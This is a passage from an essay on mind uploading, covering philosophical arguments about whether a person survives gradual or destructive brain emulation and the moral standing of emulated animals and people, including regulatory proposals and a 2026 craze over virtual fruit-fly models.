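The first premise fits how we would probably treat the two. BioDave would keep Dave's house and friends, and we would think of DigiDave as a copy. One could reject the second premise by saying that a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to them. That would be BioDave if he exists and DigiDave otherwise. But this view implies that whether DigiDave is Dave depends on what happens to a brain somewhere else, which is hard to believe.

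The optimistic argument replaces 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job:

1. Each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's.
2. If so, Dave<sub>100</sub>, who has no neurons left, is the same person as Dave.
3. So Dave survives gradual uploading.

Chalmers then speeds up the replacement from months to hours, minutes and seconds. If Dave survives all of these, it is hard to see why he would die when the whole brain changes at once, as it does in instant destructive uploading.

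A pessimist can say that survival comes in degrees, so that Dave fades away over the hundred months. Chalmers thinks the pessimist has a better reply, which is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose planks are replaced over many years is plausibly still the same ship, while one built from scratch to the same plan is a new ship. Chalmers leans towards optimism, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate to undergo destructive uploading. He would happily choose gradual uploading over continuing in an increasingly slow biological body.

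### Two uploads from one scan

Suppose technicians scan Nora's brain, which destroys it, and run the resulting program on two computers. Upload A wakes up in a virtual house and upload B in a virtual office. Assume both have experiences. Both remember Nora's childhood and believe they are her.

An hour later, A is enjoying the view and B is bored, so they are two different people. If Nora were both A and B, they would be the same person, so she can't be both. Neither upload is a better candidate for being Nora than the other.

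This is a problem for psychological theories of identity, which say that you continue as whoever inherits your memories, beliefs and preferences through the right kind of causal chain. The philosopher Eric Olson describes this view as the thinking behind uploading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* says that most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century have held some version of it. The entry also gives two ways to repair the view.

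One response is to add that a later being is you only if nobody else is psychologically continuous with you at the time. Then neither A nor B is Nora. But if the technicians start A on Monday and B, in another building, on Tuesday, Nora wakes up in A on Monday and stops existing on Tuesday, even though nothing in A has changed.

On the other repair, two people shared Nora's body all along, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. The number of people in her body then depends on later events. If somebody runs a thousand copies of the file next century, a thousand people would already have been sharing her body when it was scanned.

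Biological theories avoid the puzzle, because on them Nora died when the technicians destroyed her brain and body, and A and B are both new people. But these theories have a different problem. If surgeons moved Nora's brain into another body, the usual biological view implies that she would stay behind in her original body, without a brain, even though the person who woke up in the other body would remember being her.

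Branching theories accept that Nora continues as both uploads. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* uses the distinction between a type and its tokens: a word that appears twice on a page is one type with two tokens. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object of this kind, which can have many instances, as a book can have many copies. He points out that the leading theories of identity instead treat a mind as a particular thing.

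If somebody were about to delete upload A, the survival of another copy wouldn't reassure it, even though a novel survives when one copy burns. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, report that supporters of uploading disagree about such deletions. Some think each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so deleting it is killing. Others think a person consists mainly of memories, so deleting a branch may be acceptable if the memories survive elsewhere.

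Copying doesn't raise the same difficulty for experience. Kanai and Ma say two machines with the right organisation contain two instances of the conscious process, just as two similar brains do.

### Parfit on what matters

The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from cases like Nora's that identity is not what matters in survival. If the technicians had started only A, Nora would have had what she wanted from uploading. Starting B as well takes nothing away from A, so she has no reason to fear it as she would fear death. Yet if a person can't continue as two people, Nora no longer exists once both are running. According to Parfit, she has reason to want somebody in the future to be psychologically continuous with her, whether or not that person *is* her.

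This is persuasive when the two uploads are equally good continuations. It is harder to accept if the scan leaves Nora unharmed and, an hour later, somebody offers to kill her painlessly because her upload is already running. If psychological continuity is all that matters, she would lose little more than an hour of memories, but few people in her position would see it that way. Parfit could answer that our fear of death developed in a world without copies, but that explains the fear without showing it is mistaken.

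The question of experience also remains just as important if we give up on identity. If a program had Nora's memories and plans but felt nothing, it is hard to see what she would gain from its existence.

*Replication Ethics* (Kent 2019) suggests that we may be missing relevant facts about identity. Before anyone understood genetics, people might reasonably have said that being a child's father just meant filling the role of father. DNA then revealed a further fact that many people care about, genetic parentage. Similarly, a future science of consciousness might show that a person can have only one successor, or that an emulation on a standard computer is never the person scanned. No such evidence exists, but Kent's example shows why it would be premature to rule out either possibility.

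Philosophers are divided on whether a person survives when a teletransporter destroys their body and builds a duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards survival, and 31 percent chose death. Among those who held a psychological theory of personal identity, 67 percent chose survival, compared with 12 percent of those who held a biological one. In a later survey cited by McKenzie and colleagues, 40.1 percent chose death and 35.2 percent chose survival. The duplicate in these questions has an ordinary biological brain, so someone could expect to survive teletransportation and still doubt that an upload would feel anything.

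### Agar's wager

Someone who chooses destructive uploading has to act before these disputes are settled. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that a healthy person should refuse. He models the argument on Pascal's wager, which says that you should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, and names it "Searle's Wager" after the critic of machine minds. It has four outcomes:

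| | Computers can have conscious thoughts | They can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep your brain** | You live, but miss the largest enhancements | You live |
| **Upload and destroy your brain** | You live longer, free of disease and far more intelligent | You die, and an unconscious machine replaces you |

Wrongly agreeing to be uploaded would kill you, while wrongly refusing would mean missing some benefits. Nobody could correct the fatal mistake, and people might not even notice it, because the upload would report that the procedure had gone well. Those reports might also encourage other people to follow.

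In *Searle's Wager*, Levy (2011) objects that a rule against every action that might cause death is useless, because too many actions carry some risk. According to a summary published by IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, one of Levy's examples is crossing the road. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to be fatal than Agar supposes.

Agar accepts that the size of the risk matters, since the stakes are finite, but he argues that it is large enough to make uploading irrational. In his view, philosophical questions are so hard that even a confident defender of machine consciousness should leave, say, a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and he thinks that this or even less is enough. According to *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), he later compared uploading to a bet on one's philosophical beliefs that pays a little money if they are true and kills you if they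 are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't bet his life on it. The comparison adds little, because anyone would refuse to risk their life for a small prize, whereas uploading might offer a very large one.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the prize. Let *c* be the chance that the upload has experiences, and *s* the chance that it is you if it does. If *U* is the value of your life as a successful upload and *S* the value of your life if you refuse, uploading is the better bet when

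*c* · *s* · *U* > *S*

With Agar's 80 percent for *c*, and no doubts about identity, uploaded life has to be worth only 1.25 times as much as the alternative, so a 20 percent risk of death is not decisive by itself. Agar's table also leaves out the case in which the upload is conscious but is somebody else. If a conscious upload is equally likely to be the original person or somebody else, *s* is 0.5 and uploaded life has to be worth 2.5 times as much as the alternative.

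Agar therefore needs to show that *U* is not much larger than *S*. He expects medicine to extend lives enormously before anyone can upload, so people will have a great deal to lose if uploading kills them. He also doubts that vast intelligence would satisfy many desires we actually have. Most of us would prefer a one in ten chance of $1 million to a one in a thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average.

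Agar's prediction about medicine is uncertain. He says uploading needs a complete understanding of the brain, but *Everything and More* explains that supporters of uploading hope to copy brains without one. Which technology arrives first also matters less than which treatments a particular patient can get. Agar concedes that uploading could be rational for someone with a terminal illness. If the choice is between one more year and a 50-year life as an upload, and all years are equally good, uploading is the better bet when its chance of success is above 2 percent.

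Successful uploading could also do more harm than good. McKenzie and colleagues note that an upload might run on an operating system controlled by someone who doesn't have its interests at heart. People who believe the upload would be them have more reason to worry about this than people who expect it to be someone else.

### Whether gradual replacement is safer

Gradual uploading seems safer because the patient stays awake and can object if something goes wrong. That would help with faulty chips, since the surgeons could stop if the patient began to forget words, whereas they couldn't undo a destructive scan.

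Replacing a brain gradually wouldn't protect a person if the chips work perfectly but can't support experience. Agar compares this to Alzheimer's disease, in which people often discover a loss only when they fail at something they used to do. A person with perfect replacement chips would never fail in this way, so "the ongoing shrinkage of your mind" could go unnoticed. Chalmers expects that friends and relatives of people with partial uploads would soon find such fears faintly ridiculous. He may be right about what they would believe, but normal behaviour can't show that no experience was lost, in this or other replacement tests.

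Chalmers's best argument that a person could survive uploading depends on an unbroken stream of consciousness. If the brain stays active while robots replace its neurons with chips one at a time, experience continues from each moment to the next, and he regards that as very strong grounds for saying that the same person continues. But this assumes that experience continues as the chips take over, so replacing neurons gradually can't reassure someone who doubts that chips can support experience. It matters only for whether the resulting being, if it is conscious, is the original person.

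Even there, Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, think it makes no difference. As Weber reconstructs their argument, they compare both methods with replacing every neuron at the same instant:

1. Suppose the technicians use a scan to build an artificial brain from silicon neurons. Instant replacement produces a physically identical brain, but in the patient's head. The methods differ mainly in how far the new brain is from the old one, and it would be arbitrary if moving it past some exact distance killed the patient.
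2. Instant replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed. At 1,000 neurons a second, replacing a brain takes about 1,000 days, and it would be just as arbitrary if going slightly faster than some exact rate were fatal.
3. So a patient survives either both gradual replacement and scan-and-copy, or neither.

Weber rejects the second step. A car that gets new parts over many years is still the same car, but if mechanics throw away every part and assemble the same model from new ones, you have a new car. He explains the difference with immanent causation, in which an object's own earlier states cause its later ones. The existing brain does most of the causing at every stage of gradual replacement, but none of it in instant replacement.

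He illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as an established part after three units of time. If *r* parts change per unit, then once the process has settled down, the share of established parts is

(100 − 3*r*) / 100

That gives 97 percent if one part changes at a time, 85 percent if five do and 70 percent if ten do. If all 100 change at once, no established parts remain to cause the next state. Weber thinks survival becomes unclear somewhere below a vague threshold. He concludes that choosing gradual uploading and refusing a scan can be reasonable.

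This seems a good answer to the claim that speed can never matter, but the waiting period is questionable. A chip that copies a neuron perfectly does the neuron's whole job from the start, so it is unclear what has to happen before it becomes part of the brain. Without a waiting period, Weber could still distinguish small steps from replacing everything at once, but he would have less reason to prefer spreading the steps over a year to finishing them in an afternoon. His argument also works better for chips inside the skull than for Chalmers's version with an outside computer, where it is doubtful that a single brain persists.

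### What biostasis practitioners expect

Biostasis is the long-term preservation of people, usually after legal death, in the hope that future technology can revive them. Emulating a preserved brain directly would mean scanning and copying it. Gradual replacement would be possible only if someone first got the brain working again.

McKenzie and colleagues surveyed people who work in the field between April and June 2025. They invited 46 and received 22 responses. Fourteen of the 22 expected whole-brain emulation to be the first revival method available. The survey also asked what they thought of emulation as a way to revive *themselves*, assuming that it was done optimally and on brain-like hardware if necessary:

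| Response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect revival and continuity of experience | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards expecting it | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean against | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not be revival | 4 | 18% |

The 73 percent who at least leaned towards revival are weak evidence of what experts in general think. McKenzie and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks and a biostasis conference, and they acknowledge that people who choose this work, and may depend on it for income, are likely to be optimistic. The sample was also so small that each person accounts for almost 5 percentage points.

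The question also combined revival with continuity of experience, so the answers don't separate respondents who expected an unconscious program from those who expected a conscious stranger. Because the question allowed brain-like hardware, a supporter of integrated information theory could have answered yes while rejecting emulation on an ordinary computer. Respondents who would never want biostasis themselves had to guess how somebody they knew would answer. Still, the question comes closer to measuring belief in survival than the neuroscientist survey, which covered only whether an emulation was possible.

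One respondent said that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would stay enthusiastic, while an emulation of a doubter would probably be unhappy to learn what it was. If so, the first uploads' answers about whether they had survived would mostly reflect what the original people believed before uploading.

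## The moral standing of simulated animals and people

Deleting a program normally harms nobody except perhaps its owner. If the program is an emulation that can suffer or wants to go on living, deleting it may be much more serious, and so may copying it, pausing it or putting it through the same painful experiment a thousand times. Nobody can yet show whether a faithful emulation would have experiences, so its makers will have to decide how to treat it without knowing.

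### What makes something a moral patient

Many people think a being's interests matter for its own sake only if it is sentient. On that view, nobody could wrong an emulated fly that saw and smelled things but never felt anything good or bad.

On a second, less demanding view, consciousness is enough for some moral status. *Animus*, a paper about animals that carry human brain tissue, takes this view and holds that it makes no difference whether a brain is made of carbon or silicon. Suppose programmers emulate a mouse but leave out every circuit that makes things pleasant or unpleasant. The mouse might still consciously see its cage. If moral status requires sentience, the programmers may do what they like with the mouse, but if any experience is enough, they owe it something. It is hard to say what they owe it, because nothing they do could feel bad to it.

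On a third view, a being can have interests without having experiences. An upload that felt nothing might still make plans and object to being deleted. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, by Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, notes that a broadly Kantian account of ethics would treat rational capacities as the most relevant property. An unfeeling upload might then be a moral patient even if Seth is right about life and experience. But a chess program also pursues a goal, and nobody thinks we wrong it by switching it off, so this view needs a way to distinguish having interests from merely pursuing a goal. If Mandelbaum is right that wanting something involves feeling a certain way, the unfeeling upload has no desires to frustrate.

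Schwitzgebel and Garza try to argue for AI rights without choosing among these properties. Their first premise is that two beings can differ in moral standing only if they differ in some relevant way. Their second is that there could be AIs that do not differ from humans in any relevant way. They conclude that such AIs would deserve the same consideration as humans. The first premise is hard to deny, and it means that being a copy or being made of silicon can't by itself justify treating an emulation worse. But we can't use it alone to decide how to treat a particular emulation, because a lack of experience would be a relevant difference on most accounts.

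### Sandberg's rule

Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposed a "principle of analogy" for deciding how to treat virtual animals. Under this principle, as quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, we should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly.

The rule is easiest to apply in a laboratory. According to IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a summary of one of Sandberg's talks, an emulated mouse would be the ideal lab animal, but an experiment too painful for a living mouse may also be too painful for the software. A committee that reviews experiments on mice could apply the same standards to emulated mice without first choosing a theory of consciousness.

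Programmers could also take precautions that no vet can, such as blocking the simulated activity that accompanies pain or leaving out the pain pathways altogether. This would work for a study of eyesight, for example, but not for a test of a new painkiller.

The rule has some weaknesses. It protects an emulation only as well as people protect the original. Laboratories kill huge numbers of fruit flies with hardly any restrictions, so the rule would permit almost any treatment of a virtual fly. It also ignores probability. Someone who gives an emulated mouse a 2 percent chance of feeling pain has to treat it like a living mouse, which is reasonable if the precaution is a virtual painkiller but much less so if it means abandoning research on a serious disease. Finally, the rule needs a standard of fidelity, because a model with no pain pathways can't have the animal's capacity for pain, even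 if its makers call it an emulation.

### Pausing and deleting

If somebody stops an emulation and later restarts it from the same state, it will not notice a gap, much as a patient doesn't notice time passing under a general anaesthetic. It may still lose something, since a person emulated this way and paused for thirty years would find their friends old or dead.

Running an emulation slowly has a similar effect. Gizmodo's report on a talk by Sandberg raises the question of whether a human emulation would have a right to live in real time, so that it could interact with people outside the computer. The fly program needs about five minutes to simulate one second. At that speed, a human emulation would take 50 minutes to make a ten-second remark, and a day of its life would take 300 days.

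Deletion is harder to judge because emulation can separate harms that normally occur together in death. Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that death is usually bad for several connected reasons, since it may involve suffering and it irreversibly stops a being's experience and identity. An emulation could instead suffer a "partial death", in which it is destroyed and then restored from a backup, losing the memories formed since the backup was made. If the backup was an hour old, this may be little worse than forgetting an hour, provided the restored emulation is the same person. If it is a new person with the old one's memories, the original person has still died, even though the backup comforts their friends.

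Sandberg also considers human emulations that go badly wrong, for instance by becoming severely mentally ill. He argues that if doctors may not let a biological patient in that condition die, they may not switch off the emulation either. Researchers could end up caring for many such patients at great expense, with no realistic hope of a cure. Pausing the emulations would stop any suffering and leave open the chance of repairing them later, though a permanent pause is hard to distinguish from death.

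Aaronson suggests a way to condemn some deletions without knowing whether emulations feel anything. He opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, except perhaps by their owner. He considers the destruction worse when what is lost is more valuable, took longer to create or is harder to replace. On this principle, deleting the last copy of an emulated person should count as murder, because it deprives everyone else of a unique store of knowledge and experiences, but deleting a copy that has a backup is at worst like damaging property.

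Aaronson's principle gives even a biological naturalist a reason to protect the last copy of an emulation, but it is incomplete as an ethics. Someone could torture an emulation without breaking the rule, because torture need not destroy any information. The principle also seems to make killing a newborn baby less serious than killing a professor, since the baby has learned very little. Aaronson could answer that every baby is unique, but the same is true of every fly. His principle works better as an addition to a concern for suffering than as a replacement for it.

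### The same life a thousand times

Copying an emulation takes almost no effort compared with making the first one, so copying might easily multiply any harm or benefit. Kent asks whether it would. In his thought experiment, Alice is 21 and terminally ill. Technicians can scan her brain and run the rest of her life as an emulation, in a rich virtual world on an isolated computer. They can run it *N* times, or scan *N* different people in the same position and run each once. Kent assumes that the emulations are conscious and that each life is worth living. Every run of Alice's life is identical, and no copy knows about the others.

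If each run has value *V* and values simply add up, *N* runs of Alice are worth *NV*, as much as *N* different lives. They are also cheaper, because the technicians need only one scan. Kent finds this hard to accept, and he distinguishes two intuitions against it:

- **Replication inferiority.** Running Alice's life *N* times is less valuable than running *N* different lives.
- **Replication futility.** Running Alice's life *N* times is no more valuable than running it once.

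Suppose that each further run of Alice is worth half as much as the one before. The total, *V*(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …), stays below 2*V* even after a billion runs, while a billion different lives are worth a billion times *V*. Small differences between the runs don't raise the total much, since it would be strange if briefly seeing a slightly different shade of red gave one copy the full value of a separate life.

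One possible reason for futility is that all the runs amount to a single set of experiences. Kent points out that if only information processing matters, it is hard to say how many times a computer is running a program, because one could mentally divide every wire in two and count two computers side by side.

Kent considers only lives worth living, and the case for replication futility is much weaker when the copies are in pain. If a laboratory puts the same emulated mouse through the same painful test a thousand times, replication futility implies that the last 999 runs do no further harm. Few people who believed the first mouse suffered would accept that. Perhaps we value variety in good lives, but pain is bad for whoever feels it, no matter how many others have felt the same pain. If so, copying would multiply suffering more reliably than it would multiply happiness.

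### Birch's precautionary framework

Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, offers a more flexible approach than Sandberg's. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help people identify risks and design precautions. A system is an "investigation priority" if it falls short of this standard, but further research could plausibly make it a candidate and human activity already affects it. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, recommends that policymakers ask which of these categories, if either, a system belongs to, instead of asking whether it is sentient.

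Once something is a candidate, Birch considers it reckless or negligent to make decisions that could cause it suffering without asking what precautions are proportionate. He wants democratic bodies such as citizens' panels to settle that, by asking whether a proposed measure:

- is permissible in principle
- reduces the risk enough
- does no more harm than is reasonably necessary
- is consistent with how society treats similar risks

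The worm *C. elegans* is only an investigation priority in Birch's scheme, so even a full emulation of it would not be a sentience candidate. No such emulation exists yet. Birch began to take artificial sentience seriously in 2014, when he read that OpenWorm had put an early model of the worm's nervous system into a Lego robot, which backed away or moved forward depending on where somebody touched it. He expected an emulation of the worm's behaviour to follow soon, but it never came. One difficulty is that a single neuron can do complex work. For example, to steer towards a smell, the worm relies on a neuron in which one part of the axon tracks the position of the head and another tracks the strength of the smell.

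Adult insects and mice are candidates for sentience. Birch argues that a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse would also be a candidate if it showed the same behaviour that made the animal one. He allows that sentience may depend on processes too small to matter for behaviour, but writes that "we should not run that risk." A person can accept this argument for caution while doubting functionalism.

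Birch asks for a copy of the neurons as well as the behaviour. The digital sphinx shows that behaviour alone would be a poor standard. He also wants regulators to discount "gaming", in which a system or its designer produces the usual signs of sentience because people take them as evidence.

Birch also criticises Susan Schneider's proposal to give possibly conscious AI the same legal protection as other sentient beings. In a country where the law does not protect laboratory rats, AI given the same protection as those rats would have none. The same objection applies to Sandberg's rule. Birch's framework avoids it, because a panel can decide that both emulated and living flies need more protection than the law now gives living ones.

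The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a much stronger measure, a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks creating it. Birch thinks the ban deserves debate but leans towards licences. To get one, a company or laboratory would have to follow a code of practice, which might require it to:

- justify the work to an independent panel
- publish any behaviour that would count as a sign of sentience in an animal
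- disclose how many sentience candidates it creates, and of what kind

Birch wants such rules to "run ahead" of the technology. There may be only a few years to write them before a fly is emulated, according to estimates that the Allen Institute reported.

### Virtual flies in September 2026

Birch feared that people would treat emulated animals as playthings because they are made of software. On 3 September 2026, HHMI Janelia, Google Research and their partners released the connectome of the male fly. According to Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026), a Chinese news report, a craze for playing with it began two days later, when Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, demonstrated a model based on the map that he had connected to a fly in Minecraft. The virtual insect could fly, groom itself and look for food. Within two weeks, other people had virtual flies playing Doom and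 Beat Saber, parking cars, slicing kebabs and writing posts on LinkedIn. Mineault reports that somebody also set one up to trade cryptocurrency.

Another project connected a fly model to Super Mario 64 but required users to supply their own copy of the game. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, found it ironic that Nintendo has more rights over Mario than the fly has over its connectome.

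The Reddit user who worried about torture was not the only person uneasy about this. Mineault, who flatly denied that virtual fly brains are conscious, added that there is no fly "Torment Nexus". The term comes from an internet joke about technologists who build the horrors that science fiction warned them against.

In a full loop from sensing to action, the picture on the screen would stimulate the fly's visual neurons, activity would spread through the connectome to the motor neurons, and the resulting movement would change the picture. Most of the demonstrations Mineault could check, including the Beat Saber fly, don't work like this. Some projects add a flexible program on top of the connectome and train it to choose the actions, much as the digital sphinx's decoder learned to walk. Others apply backpropagation, the standard training method for artificial neural networks, to the connectome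 itself. In such cases, he writes, "the connectome is beside the point." Huxiu reports that participating developers described the flies as calculations based on biological data and human-written rules, with no feelings or consciousness.

The missing loop isn't enough to prove Mineault's conclusion, because a dreaming person has experiences while hardly any signals pass from the senses to the muscles. The missing loop does show that the fly's own organisation contributes little to the performance, so the performance isn't evidence either way about whether the simulation has a fly's experiences.

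All three main views support his denial, but for different reasons. Functionalists can point out that the models lack much of the fly's organisation, which is a strong reason today but will weaken as the models improve. Biological naturalists and supporters of integrated information theory object to the computer itself, so they would say the same about a perfect emulation on a laptop. Their objection depends on their theories being right. "Almost certainly not conscious" would be more accurate than "not conscious", though the difference hardly matters in a reply to someone worried about torture.

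Webb also thinks the fly connectome is unlikely to be sentient, and he doesn't want the experiments to stop. But the lack of respect bothers him, because the data came from a living animal and because this connectome might one day be an ancestor of a sentient AI. He asks what people will do with the connectome of a cat or a human baby if they treat a fly's as a toy.

The point about ancestry is weak, as Webb half admits by calling it highly speculative. Being an ancestor of something that matters does not make a thing matter itself. His worry about habits is better, and it doesn't require the fly to feel anything. It resembles Kant's view that people should not be cruel to animals because doing so makes them crueller to one another. Nobody has studied whether playing with virtual flies makes people careless about more faithful emulations. The craze also made some people ask about the welfare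 of simulated animals for the first time, which may help.

### The costs of being wrong

If faithful emulations can suffer but their makers assume they can't, the makers could cause an enormous amount of suffering. Birch warns of an "explosion of suffering" if researchers experiment on emulated animals without limit. Because a virtual insect or mouse can't talk, he expects people to dismiss it as casually as they have long dismissed living insects. He has the opposite worry about chatbots, which people may credit with feelings because they write so well.

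Averages can also mislead when there are many copies of a model, because the copies are alike and presumably either all feel something or all feel nothing. Suppose a thousand people each run a fly model that has a 0.24 percent chance of feeling anything, the figure from the made-up example for the existing model. The average is 2.4 sentient flies, but there is a 99.76 percent chance that the number is zero and a 0.24 percent chance that it is a thousand. A cautious person may still want to guard against the second case. Laboratories, however, already use millions of living flies, each of which is far more likely to feel something.

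Assuming too readily that software suffers can also do harm. Birch notes that mistaken campaigns for AI could distract from the needs of sentient animals. Money and committee time spent on the Beat Saber fly would do more good if spent on living insects instead.

Unnecessary restrictions could also delay a substitute for animal experiments. Birch sees such a substitute as a significant opportunity, because researchers could control an emulation much more precisely than an animal. But if functionalism is right, the more faithfully an emulated mouse reproduces a mouse's response to pain, the more useful it is for replacing painful experiments and the more likely it is to feel pain. A perfect emulation on an ordinary computer would give the same results without the suffering if integrated information theory or biological naturalism is right.

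The number of runs matters too. Let *p* be the chance that an emulated mouse feels what a living mouse would feel in the same experiment. Replacing one mouse with *n* runs reduces the expected amount of suffering only if

*n* · *p* < 1

If *p* is 50 percent, two runs already cancel the benefit. If *p* is 2 percent, the limit is 50. Extra runs are cheap, so a laboratory that used to test twenty mice might run an emulation twenty thousand times, and then even a *p* of 1 percent would make things worse. (This counts every run in full. Anyone who accepts replication futility for pain would count only the runs that differ.)

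Building an emulation to replace lab animals also uses animals. Sandberg predicts, according to Inverse, that the earliest attempts will use species with well-understood nervous systems, such as pond snails and fruit flies, and that mice will come later. Researchers would need animals for mapping and recording only once, while an accurate emulation could replace others for decades, so the exchange may well be worth it. Many experiments don't need an emulated brain at all. A simulated liver could help test whether a drug is poisonous, and no main view of consciousness gives any reason to worry about the liver.

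A complete ban on emulating animals would be hard to reconcile with current animal research. *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, a set of recommendations about brain tissue grown in the laboratory, argues that it would be inconsistent to prohibit research on tissue that might be sentient while allowing harmful research on mice, which are certainly sentient. The same reasoning applies to emulated mice. But it only supports consistency, which someone who thinks much animal research is wrong could achieve by restricting both emulations and research on live animals.

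### Rules for different levels of fidelity

One rule for every model would be too strict for the game demonstrations or too lax for a faithful copy of a mouse. A policy that combined Sandberg's analogy with Birch's idea of proportionate precautions might look like this:

| Model | Grounds for concern | Possible policy |
|---|---|---|
| A connectome stored in a file | None, because nothing is running | No protection |
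| Today's fly models and game demonstrations | Very slight, because they lack learning, needs and most pain pathways | No limits, but developers say what the model leaves out |
| A fly model with working pain pathways, hunger and learning, partly checked against living flies | It might become a sentience candidate | Developers publish signs of sentience and avoid needless simulated injury |
| A faithful emulation of an adult fly | It is a sentience candidate by Birch's standard | Licence, independent review and a limit on painful runs |
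| A faithful emulation of a mouse | Hardly anyone doubts that mice are sentient | The same review as for living mice, and a limit on the total number of runs |
| A faithful emulation of a person | The original had a full mental life and plans for the future | Consent before scanning, no harmful experiments, and no deletion against the emulation's wishes |

The third row matters most in practice, because programmers will probably add the missing features one at a time. No single update will turn a toy into a sentience candidate, and a developer who adds hunger to make a game more fun may not notice that anything important has changed. Regulators could therefore list certain features in advance, such as pain pathways that researchers have checked against living animals, and require a new review whenever a project adds one.

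The choice of hardware could matter too. If integrated information theory is right, a faithful emulation might suffer on a brain-like chip but not on an ordinary computer. A laboratory that had to run a painful experiment could use the ordinary computer, and the only drawback would be that it runs more slowly. Functionalists would not expect this to reduce suffering, but they would have no reason to object to it.

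The last row raises problems that a research licence can't solve. People could copy, edit or erase an uploaded person in an instant, and a stolen copy might end up anywhere. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that protecting emulations depends more on well-designed institutions than on individual conscience, and that several competing institutions would protect them better than one central authority. Competition would let an upload leave a bad host for a better one, but only if the bad host had to let it go and could not keep a copy. Collins sees insect emulation as an opportunity to develop guidelines for emulated minds before anyone can emulate a human.
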